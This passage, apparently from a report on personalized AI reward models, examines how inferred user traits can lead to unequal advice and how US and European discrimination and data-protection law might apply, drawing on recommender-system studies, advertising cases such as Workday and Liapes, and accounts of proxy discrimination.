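A personalized reward model may learn only from which answers a user picks, without access to the user's writing. The question is then whether those choices alone reveal protected traits. The closest published research is on recommender systems, many of which learn a vector for each user much like those in P-RLHF.

In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of recommender on MovieLens, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. The recommenders saw only which films each person had rated. The team then trained a separate classifier to predict gender and age from the resulting vectors, using 80% of the users, and tested it on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of each group's accuracy, so random guessing between two groups gives 50%.

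| Data and trait | Random guessing | Accuracy from the user vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Films, gender | 50% | 70–75% |
| Films, age in three groups | 33% | 57–62% |
| Music, gender | 50% | 62–68% |
| Music, age in three groups | 33% | 33–34% |

The recommenders were not given users' gender, but their vectors still contained a good deal of information about it. The film vectors also revealed age fairly well, while the music vectors hardly revealed it at all, so a result for one trait or dataset may not hold for another.

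Other kinds of choice can also reveal traits. Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *From Beats to Breaches*, predicted the country of 739 Spotify users from their public playlists with an F1 score of 0.18, which is poor but well above a random classifier's 0.04. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, instead inferred traits from the items a recommender suggested to each person, with accuracy of up to 76%. An outsider might likewise learn something about a user from the answers a personalized assistant gives them.

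Some evidence comes from people who label text for AI training, a task closer to judging a chatbot's answers. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) reports that vectors learned from people's labelling decisions formed clusters with different demographics, although the method used no demographic information. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that a model could predict individual ratings well without demographics, but that the survey answers it used instead predicted race and gender far better than chance. Leaving a trait out of the inputs therefore doesn't make the predictions independent of it.

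Comparisons of chatbot answers probably leak less about protected traits than MovieLens ratings do, for two reasons. MovieLens users rated about 165 films each, chosen from a catalogue of more than 3,000, while a chatbot user usually chooses between a few answers that the system has written. Also, the personal terms that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to real users' comparisons predicted almost nothing, so they may contain little that a classifier could use to infer traits. These reasons no longer apply if a developer adds conversation text or a written profile.

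To test the careers assistant, the auditor would recruit volunteers who state their sex, age and other traits, then train a simple classifier to predict each trait from whatever the system stores about them. The auditor would report how much more accurate the classifier is than always guessing the most common group, with separate error rates for each group.

A small gain doesn't rule out unequal advice. Suppose that women's values of w average 0.45 and men's 0.55, that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that there are as many women as men. The best way to guess sex from w is to call everyone above 0.5 a man, which is right only about 60% of the time. But the system also switches between the two answers at 0.5, so about 60% of men see answer A, compared with 40% of women.

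### Guessing from a bare question

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no personal details, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. Each trait had two options, and the right response was to decline.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models did not consistently decline more often. Most models guessed that the writer was a man more often than a woman, and nearly all defaulted to White, urban, well-off and highly educated writers. When models guessed that a woman was asking, the question was often about care, education or travel planning.

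The prompt asked for a guess, so these rates measure how readily a model guesses on request, not whether it guesses when it simply answers the question. Panda and colleagues therefore compared three models' ordinary answers with answers written for a man and for a woman, using a program that measures how far apart two texts are in meaning. On average, the ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. The other gaps were between 0.01 and 0.02.

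Panda and colleagues conclude that the inferred gender shapes the answer, but the subject of the question could explain the same pattern. A question about cybersecurity might lead a model both to guess "man" and to write a technical answer. That answer may resemble the man's version even if the guess had no influence on it. To separate the two explanations, an auditor has to keep the question the same and change only the gender cue, as in a matched-user test.

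Telling the models to abstain nearly eliminated their guesses about gender and race. This is an easy and sensible precaution, but a model that no longer states its guesses may still write the same answers. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, so a developer would have to repeat the test on its own model.

### Why a 90% accurate guess can usually be wrong

When a trait is rare, a system that guesses correctly for most users can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose the careers assistant guesses whether each user is over 60, and it is right 90% of the time both for people over 60 and for everyone else. If 50 of 1,000 users are over 60, the assistant correctly flags 45 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 younger users. About two thirds of the 140 people it flags are therefore not over 60.

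Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any group size. If p is the share of users with the trait, s is the share of those users whom the system flags, and c is the share of other users whom it correctly leaves alone, then:

share of flags that are right = s · p / [s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p)]

With s and c both at 0.9 and p at 0.05, this is 0.045 / 0.140, or 32%.

| Share of users with the trait | Share of flags that are wrong |
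|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 92% |

The overall accuracy is 90% in every row. In the 5% row, a system that never flagged anybody would be right 95% of the time. To get half of its flags right in that row, the system could wrongly flag at most about 4.7% of the other users, less than half its present error rate. The problem matters most for small religious and ethnic minorities, where a developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy even though the system is wrong about most of the people it flags.

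### What happens to users the system misreads

If the assistant starts flagged users at w = 0.45 and everyone else at 0.55, then 140 users see answer B on their first question, 95 of them because the assistant guessed their age wrong. Those 95 can't correct the guess because they don't know about it.

The assistant could allow for its errors by treating the flag as a 32% chance that the user is over 60. Flagged users would then start at 0.32 × 0.45 + 0.68 × 0.55 = 0.52, and everyone would see answer A. This would prevent the mistakes in this example. But the starting value would still depend on a guess about age, and in a closer case that guess could change the advice.

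Errors in guessing sex also complicate the audit. Suppose the assistant starts users it takes for women at 0.45 and everyone else at 0.55, so that only the first group sees answer B first. Suppose also that it makes mistakes at the rates in Zaman and Garimella's study, where the model labelled half of the women and about 8% of the men as women. If the auditor groups users by the sex they report, 50% of women and about 8% of men see answer B first, a gap of about 42 percentage points. If the auditor groups them by the assistant's guess, the gap is 100 points, because the guess determines the first answer. The auditor needs the first comparison to see which group bears the burden and the second to see how the system uses its guess.

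In this example, the women who see answer B are those whose conversations resemble what the model associates with women. A woman who asks about Linux may get the same advice as most men, while another with the same career and the same question gets answer B because she has also asked about childcare. The 8% of men who see answer B have conversations that fit the same pattern, so the assistant has treated them as women. Whether they could claim sex discrimination depends on the legal standard.

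## Choosing the legal standard for a personalized service

A man whom the careers assistant wrongly classifies as a woman could have a discrimination claim under some laws but not others. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act forbids denying someone equal service because of an "actual or perceived" trait, so a claim can rest on a wrong inference. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which applies to businesses, also covers people who are only perceived to have a protected trait. Title VII doesn't mention perceived traits, and US courts have disagreed about whether it protects people whom an employer has misclassified.

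An auditor can find the right standard by asking five questions in order: where the users and the company are, what kind of service it is, which traits the law protects there, who is responsible for the decision, and whether a claimant must prove intent. The same software can be subject to different standards in different places.

### The place, the service and the trait

US federal discrimination law is divided mainly by sector. Title VII covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit. Section 1981, an older statute, forbids race discrimination in contracts of any kind, but no federal statute forbids sex discrimination by businesses in general. If the hypothetical company sells its careers assistant directly to the public, a woman who gets worse advice may have no federal claim, whereas Title VII applies if an employer uses the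 same assistant to decide whom to promote.

State and local laws fill much of this gap. The District of Columbia's law applies to anyone who gives people there access to a service, even if the provider has no physical premises and charges nothing, so it could cover a free chatbot. In Europe, the directives on work cover vocational guidance, and the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act expressly covers careers advice.

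Lists of protected traits differ widely, for example in how they treat political opinion. A chatbot may be able to infer a user's political opinions, and many developers assume that these have the same protection as religion.

| Law | What it covers | Political opinion | Can a neutral practice violate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Not protected | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing | Not protected | Yes |
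| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Not protected | Disputed |
| California's Unruh Act | Businesses generally | Not listed, but the list is not exhaustive | No, except in some disability cases |
| D.C. Human Rights Act | Work, housing and services to the public | Party affiliation protected | Yes |
| EU Directive 2000/78/EC | Employment and occupation | Not protected | Yes |
| Dutch General Equal Treatment Act | Work, goods, services and careers advice | Protected | Yes |

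The European directive protects "religion or belief". In *WABE*, a 2021 ruling on headscarves at work, the EU's Court of Justice distinguished belief in this sense from political opinion, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists separately. National law can protect political opinion too, as Dutch law does. An assistant that gave conservatives and socialists different careers advice would therefore raise a discrimination question in Amsterdam that it might not raise in Houston.

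### Who is responsible for the model's choice

One company may train the reward model, another may run the assistant, and a third may offer it to its staff. The leading US case on dividing responsibility for such a system concerns Workday, which sells software that screens job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

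In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected, at an early stage, Workday's defence that it was only a software vendor. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and the complaint plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview. It made no difference that software did this job instead of a person. But the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because the complaint didn't show that Workday found workers for employers.

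The judge had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knew that its tool screened out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it didn't. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The court reasoned that nobody would then be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

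The careers assistant is further from this line because it gives advice and doesn't reject anyone. But if an employer relies on it to tell staff about senior posts, a woman it steers towards "a steadier role" may never apply, so the employer never has to turn her down. It is an open question whether a court would call that a delegated employment function. The answer would probably depend on whether the assistant controls who hears about the post.

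A vendor may also be directly liable under state law. In June 2026 the same court let claims against Workday proceed under California's employment statute (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The judge held that this connection to California was sufficient even for applicants who live elsewhere, and that Workday's liability did not depend on its customers'. An auditor should therefore record where the company builds and operates the model as well as where its users live.

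### What counts as intent

In US law, a claim of disparate treatment requires showing that the defendant acted "because of" a protected trait. The Supreme Court's best-known explanation of that phrase is in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts put qualified veterans ahead of everyone else for many civil-service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney scored well on the exams but kept losing to veterans with lower scores. The Court ruled for the state, holding that lawmakers act with a discriminatory purpose only if they choose a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* concerned the Constitution, but courts also use its test when they apply discrimination statutes.

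Suppose the careers company discovers that the phrase "I was wondering whether" lowers w for more women than men. *Feeney* suggests that the company has no discriminatory purpose if it keeps the rule because the phrase predicts what users choose, even though it knows about the effect. It does have one if it keeps the rule because it wants fewer women to apply for senior posts. The model's scores are identical in both cases, so evidence of the company's purpose has to come from emails, design documents and testimony.

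Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" when applied to AI systems. A model has no purposes of its own, and a complex model's behaviour may reveal little about what its developers intended. The Workday litigation fits this view so far. Mobley first alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, but after two rounds of motions to dismiss he was proceeding only on disparate impact.

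Discriminatory intent is much easier to prove when a system openly uses a protected trait, because it doesn't require ill will. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, saying it wanted to protect their future children. The Supreme Court held that an explicit sex-based rule was disparate treatment whatever the company's motive.

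An accurate generalization is no defence either. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), women had to pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court held that the higher charge violated Title VII because many individual women would not live longer than the average man.

The practice at issue in *Manhart* closely resembles the use of a group prior. If the careers assistant starts women at w = 0.45 and men at 0.55, the company may be able to show that these are the true averages for its users, but the pension fund made much the same argument and lost.

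Most of the models described earlier fall between these cases. A user vector may contain information about sex, and the reward may depend on it, although nobody wrote a rule to that effect. A claimant could argue that the company chose a system that treats users according to sex, which is enough under *Johnson Controls*. The company could reply that nobody adopted any such rule, so only *Feeney* applies. The courts have not settled this. The company's position gets worse if an audit finds the dependence and the company does nothing, because *Feeney* also covers a decision to "reaffirm" a policy. Knowledge alone isn't purpose, but the company could no longer claim that the effect was accidental.

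### What courts have said about personalized advertising

The nearest precedents concern advertising on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta also predicts what each user will respond to and chooses what to show them. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Upturn and Northeastern University bought job ads with identical targeting, without asking for a mostly male or female audience. Facebook showed the lumber-industry ads to an audience that was 90% male and the supermarket-cashier ads to one that was 85% female.

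The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in 2022 and settled the same year. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an ad with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more alike. Under targets the department announced in January 2023, the difference between the groups had to be 10% or less for about 92% of housing ads by sex, and for 81% by estimated race. The system covers housing, employment and credit, but Brody points out that it leaves out education, health care and insurance. The settlement sets no precedent, but it shows that a company can measure and limit such a disparity on a large scale.

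In *Liapes v. Facebook*, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old who wanted life insurance, alleged that Facebook had not shown her several life insurance ads because of her age and sex. One had gone only to men aged 30 to 49. Facebook required every user to state a birth date and gender, let advertisers select audiences by both, and allegedly gave both heavy weight in its own delivery algorithm. Facebook said its tools were neutral and at most had an uneven effect, which the Unruh Act does not forbid.

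The California Court of Appeal (2023) disagreed. It held that Liapes had alleged intentional discrimination because the tools expressly relied on age and gender, so she did not have to infer intent from the results alone. The court also rejected Facebook's aim of showing people relevant ads as a justification, because a business can't treat customers differently based on a personal characteristic just because doing so is profitable. It contrasted such treatment with conditions that any customer could meet, such as presenting a coupon.

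Any user of the careers assistant can pick a bold answer, so a higher w earned that way resembles the coupon. But a lower starting w for women is a condition that men never have to overcome.

The court was also willing to treat Facebook as responsible for restrictions that advertisers had selected, because Facebook offered the choices, approved the ads and delivered them. In *Shah v. Woodbury University* (2025), a 37-year-old man sued a university, but not Facebook, for aiming its ads at women aged 18 to 24. *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads*, on Eric Goldman's blog (2025), explains that he lost because his own complaint said Facebook's algorithm would have discriminated whatever audience the university chose, so the university could not have given Facebook substantial help in discriminating. A business that merely licenses an assistant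 could use a similar argument if the vendor's model would have treated users the same way without the business's instructions.

The third case, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms*, concerns the delivery algorithm alone. A civil rights group alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users. In July 2025 the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss the claim that this steering denies Black users the "full and equal enjoyment" of a service. The service is the delivery of personalized ads, so the claim doesn't require that a college turned anyone away.

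The ruling offers little help to someone trying to prove intentional discrimination, because Judge Yvonne Williams never explained what would make an algorithm's choice intentional. Meta had argued that the complaint showed neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams answered under a heading about disparate impact, cited cases on that theory, and found a sufficient link between the algorithm and the disparity. Earlier in the order, she accepted as "archetypal" an allegation that Meta acted at least partly for a discriminatory reason. That passage gives some support to Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case and says that the court upheld both theories.

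The consumer-protection claims may matter just as much to companies that advertise personalization. The plaintiff says that Meta misled users by promising the ads most relevant to them while selecting ads partly by race. The provisions at issue don't require a claimant to show that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that any user was misled. A careers company that promises "advice based on your own goals" while starting women and men at different values of w would risk the same complaint.

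Most of these rulings came at the pleading stage, where judges assume that the allegations are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation, so no court in these cases has found that Meta discriminated. The Workday case has gone further but has not reached a verdict. In 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In March 2026 it again let disparate-impact claims go ahead, as Mealey's (2026) reported in *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*.

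### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Intent is hard to prove, so much depends on whether a claimant can rely on discriminatory effects instead, a theory known as disparate impact. The federal government has been withdrawing from this theory for more than a year. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Executive Order 14281).

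In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programs receiving federal money. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the agencies. Someone denied equal service by a federally funded careers program therefore loses more from this change than someone with a Title VII claim.

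The Office of Legal Counsel followed on June 9, 2026 with its opinion on Title VII. The office argues that guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, are unconstitutional because they impose liability for effects alone and push employers to make decisions based on race. It considers disparate impact only a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*).

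The opinion would make an employer's defence easier, according to the Justice Department's summary. The employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, and the claimant would always have to identify an equally effective alternative with a less unequal result. Title VII requires the employer to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In the stockroom example from the first section, an employer who can't show that workers need to be six feet tall loses under the statute, but under the opinion the applicants would also have to identify an alternative, such as the step stool.

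But the opinion doesn't amend Title VII, and it leaves private and state-law claims in place, as the National Law Review (2026) notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. It doesn't bind the courts either. Banks and colleagues point out that it can't displace *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that recognized disparate impact, or the 1991 statute that wrote the theory into Title VII. A later administration could also reverse the opinion. A developer who stops measuring disparities because federal agencies have lost interest would take a considerable risk, especially since a claim may concern advice the system gave years earlier.

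Banks and colleagues think that, in the longer term, the Supreme Court's recent decisions on race could lead it to strike down disparate-impact provisions or reinterpret them to require intent. They cite *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 ruling that narrowed the effects test in voting law. They acknowledge that *Callais* did not change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, so this is a prediction about how the Court might extend its reasoning.

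Where the theory still applies, it may suit algorithms well. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that an algorithm is easier to challenge than a human manager because anyone with access can run it again on altered inputs. An algorithm also gives plaintiffs a common practice to challenge. A famous case against Walmart failed because thousands of managers had made separate decisions and the plaintiffs couldn't identify a common practice. In the Workday case, the court accepted the use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy".

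A personalized model complicates the argument but doesn't defeat it. Each user has a different w, but the company applies the same scoring function to everybody, so an auditor can still rerun it if the company kept the logs described earlier. Kim and Eisler themselves say that the main obstacle is information, since people can't challenge a disparity they can't see, and the woman who receives answer B can't see hers.

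### Credit and the states

The change has gone furthest in credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognized an "effects test" for decades. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective from July 21. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (Venable, 2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

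The same rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). This matters for assistants because they may influence whether someone applies long before a lender makes a decision. Suppose a bank's chatbot tends to tell women to wait and build savings first. With the effects test gone and the discouragement rule narrower, those women have weaker grounds for a legal claim unless they can show that the bot responded to their sex.

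Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May 2026, did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, the revised rule applies to lenders. A cautious auditor would still measure effects, because a court could restore the old test and state law may apply anyway.

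State AI laws are diverging. A Texas statute, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. An Illinois amendment that took effect the same day forbids employers to use AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if it has the effect of discriminating, and bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect, so developers with users there need to check the current text.

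If an employer used the assistant's w to choose people for promotion, the uneven effect on women of the rule about "I was wondering whether" could violate the Illinois law without any proof of intent. The Texas AI statute would require intent, although Title VII would still apply to the employer.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

Liability under European law depends on the treatment rather than the motive, so an algorithm's lack of intent is less of an obstacle to a claim. The important choice is between direct and indirect discrimination, because a company can try to justify only the indirect kind in general. Direct discrimination is allowed only under specific exceptions and a wider allowance for age. A developer would therefore much prefer a court to classify the discrimination as indirect.

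Discrimination can be direct even when the company uses a different word for the trait. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The Court of Justice called this direct sex discrimination, even though no man had applied, because only women can be refused work for that reason. If the careers assistant lowers w whenever a user mentions being pregnant, that would very likely be direct discrimination too.

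*CHEZ* (2015) extends the idea to a decision about a place. A Bulgarian electricity company installed meters about six metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, but at a readable height elsewhere. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and left that finding to the Bulgarian court. The complainant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma, but the Court held that she could rely on the race directive. A user could use the same reasoning if an assistant wrongly took them for a member of an ethnic minority.

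In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers are too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect, because some learned features are so closely tied to a protected trait that using them amounts to using the trait. A hiring tool that marks down graduates of women's colleges is a clear example. Their argument is persuasive for such features, but it is harder to make when a model combines hundreds of weak signals, each of which also describes many people outside the group. Cautious phrasing is one of those weak signals, so relying on it fits indirect discrimination more naturally.

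The burden of proof also favours claimants. Once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average than men. The Court held that the employer had to prove the system was not discriminatory. A company that keeps no record of how it calculated w could face the same burden.

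Two Dutch rulings apply these ideas to personalization. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Facebook users and had not justified it. The campaign group Global Witness had run ads without selecting an audience by sex. More than nine in ten of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women, while an ad for a mechanic was shown almost entirely to men. The Institute's rulings are not binding, but unlike the American orders, this one includes a finding about Meta's conduct.

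The other ruling concerns Breeze, a Dutch dating app that learned from users' choices. It predicted how likely two users were to like each other and used the prediction to decide whose profile to show. The company suspected that people with darker skin or a non-Dutch background were appearing less often because other users liked them less, and asked the Institute to rule on the algorithm. In September 2023 the Institute decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination, even though the app had not asked users about their ethnicity and was only following their preferences.

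A developer of a personalized reward model could fairly object that Breeze's users were harmed by other people's preferences, whereas a careers assistant follows the user's own. That objection holds if w is estimated only from that woman's choices, but not if it comes from a group prior, because she then gets advice that other women preferred.

### Data-protection rules on guesses

European law can also restrict the inference itself, before anyone receives different advice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not on this list. So the assistant may need explicit consent to infer that a user is a socialist, but not that she is a woman, even though EU equality law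 protects women and the EU employment directive doesn't protect socialists.

The prohibition can cover information that a user never stated. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that it covered publishing the name of someone's partner, because doing so could indirectly disclose their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company wanted it. A developer therefore can't defend storing a guess about a user's religion by showing that the guess was wrong.

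It is less clear how far this rule extends to a learned vector. A profile that includes "probably Muslim" plainly falls within it. Read literally, the rule might also cover a list of unlabelled numbers from which a specialist could predict religion slightly better than chance, but then it would also cover a great deal of ordinary data about people. An auditor should at least find out whether anyone at the company has trained a classifier on the vectors, since its output would be a recorded inference about each user. The rule also complicates the audit itself, which may need the same sensitive data to test for discrimination. The simplest solution is to recruit volunteers who give explicit consent.

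The GDPR also lets users request their personal data, including data the company has inferred, ask the company to correct mistakes, and object to some kinds of profiling. A user whom the assistant has wrongly marked as over 60 could use these rights to discover and challenge the guess. But most people would learn very little from a vector or a value of w unless the company explained it.

### Whether the advertising cases reach an assistant's answers

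None of the American advertising rulings concerns a chatbot. Whether they apply to chatbots will probably matter more to developers than any other open question here.

There is a good case that an assistant's answers are a service that users have a right to enjoy equally. In *Equal Rights Center*, the personalized selection of information was itself such a service. An assistant's answers fit that description better than ads do, since people come to the assistant for its answers and may pay for them. Responsibility is also simpler to assign because no advertiser shares it.

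Meta and Facebook also relied on Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. Both courts rejected the defence at this stage, essentially because the plaintiffs were challenging the companies' own steering. The defence is even weaker for a company whose model writes the answer, because it is harder to argue that the content is someone else's.

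Brody also cites *Henderson v. United States* (1950), a case about segregated railway dining cars. The railway defended its seating rules by pointing to low demand from Black passengers. The Supreme Court held that the railway could not answer a passenger who was refused service by saying that "on the average, persons like him are served". An assistant that gives a woman the answer most women prefer relies on an average in much the same way. *Henderson* applied a railway statute that does not govern chatbots, so its reasoning is useful but not binding here.

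On the other side, an ad can tell someone about an opportunity they would otherwise miss. Liapes alleged that insurance offers change or expire, so people who saw them first had an advantage. Any loss to the woman who gets answer B is less definite, because she can ask a follow-up question, she already knows about the senior post, and B may suit her better. The company could say that it gave her and the man the same service, since each received the answer that the system predicted they would like most.

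Facebook made a similar argument in *Liapes*, suggesting that the plaintiff might have received other ads that were more valuable to her. The court refused to consider this argument only because it depended on facts outside the complaint, so it could still succeed at trial.

Because advice is also a form of speech, a company could argue that the First Amendment lets a court require it to serve everyone but not dictate what it tells them. Human career counsellors have considerable freedom to advise clients differently, and a rule that made every difference suspect would make personalization nearly impossible. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in a case about a teenager's death, but the ruling came at an early stage and leaves the question open.

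The case for extending the rulings is stronger when the answer controls access to something. An assistant that lists senior vacancies for men but omits them for women does what Facebook allegedly did with insurance ads, and delivering the list through chat seems unlikely to justify a different result. The case is weakest for differences in tone or style. The two hypothetical answers fall in between, since both users learn about the senior post but only one is encouraged to pursue it.

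How the trait affects the answer also matters. *Liapes* depended on fields for age and gender that Facebook collected and allegedly used. A careers assistant that guesses a user's sex and sets w accordingly is similar, because the company would have built the classification into its own system, which would use the guess as it would a stated gender. In California or the District of Columbia, a developer should assume that such a design is unlawful for career advice. If the assistant responds only to the phrase "I was wondering whether", a Californian claimant would have to show that the phrase was a proxy for sex, since the Unruh Act doesn't cover neutral practices.

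## Deciding whether a signal is a proxy for a protected trait

The phrase "I was wondering whether" is a proxy for sex if it stands in for sex when the careers assistant scores answers. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes a feature a proxy, and which definition is used can decide a legal case.

*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) uses P for the possible proxy, S for the protected (or "suspect") trait, and T for the target, which is whatever the model is meant to predict. For a bank, T might be whether a borrower will repay, while for a personalized reward model it is which answer the user would prefer.

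The simplest definition, that P is a proxy for S if the two correlate, makes almost everything a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele that predicts who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race, because the allele is much more closely connected to the disease than race is. Correlation also depends on which population the auditor examines. Tschantz imagines a correlation between P and S that is strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Similarly, using the phrase "I was wondering whether" could correlate with sex among British users but not among Indian users. Most accounts therefore add a further condition.

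### Signals that work only through the trait

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, identify a proxy by asking why the signal is useful. They imagine a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Suppose the law forbids the insurer to use genetic information. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model already had everyone's genetic information, membership would probably add nothing to its predictions, so membership is a proxy for that information.

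Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even if mostly Black applicants pay the higher price, because it would still predict claims in a model that included everyone's race. This assumes that other data, such as income, explained any racial differences in life expectancy.

An auditor can turn this into a test by predicting T from P, then adding S and checking whether P still helps. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives a toy example. A bank predicts loan defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold, and each explains half of the variation. When a statistician adds marital status, the share explained by each drops to zero, because they predicted default only by revealing who was divorced.

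Now suppose that the careers assistant has 1,000 users, half of them women, and that 60% of the women and 40% of the men prefer answer B, the steadier role. Ten of the women attended a women's college, and six of those ten prefer B. Since 50% of all users prefer B, attendance seems to predict a taste for security. But 60% of the other women prefer B too, so attendance adds nothing once the auditor knows the user's sex. (A real audit would need far more than ten graduates.)

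Hellman objects that this account misses a case she calls Unintentional Redlining. In this case, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and it disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Many people would call zip code a proxy for race here, but zip code also reflects wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race.

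The objection works against a strict version of the account, in which P predicts T only through S. Prince and Schwarcz require only that the usefulness come "at least in part" from the link with the protected group, so zip code is a proxy if some of its usefulness comes through race. But for many signals that correlate with sex, a little of their usefulness will come through sex, so an auditor who adopts this looser version should report how much of a signal's usefulness comes through the protected trait.

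Heavy overlap between P and S also creates a statistical problem. Tschantz describes two features that predict T equally well. Ridge regression, a common method, gives either one a weight of 1 if it is alone in the model and 0.5 if both are present. An auditor who starts with the first feature will conclude that it is a proxy for the second, and one who starts with the second will conclude the reverse. The auditor can't tell from the data which is right without knowing something about where the features came from.

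Prince and Schwarcz also distinguish reasons S might be useful, which affect what a developer can do about it. In one example, a job suits tall people, but the model has no data on height or sex. It learns to use applicants' Netflix viewing as a sign of their sex, and so of their height. Including data on height would remove the reason to do this. The gene for Huntington's disease is different because nothing else predicts the disease as well. A model without data on the gene will keep finding substitutes for it, such as visits to a support group's website.

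In the careers assistant, sex is more like the height example. It is at best a rough guide to a user's taste for ambition, which the company could learn about by asking new users a few direct questions. Signals of sex would then be less useful to the model.

### Links that come from past injustice

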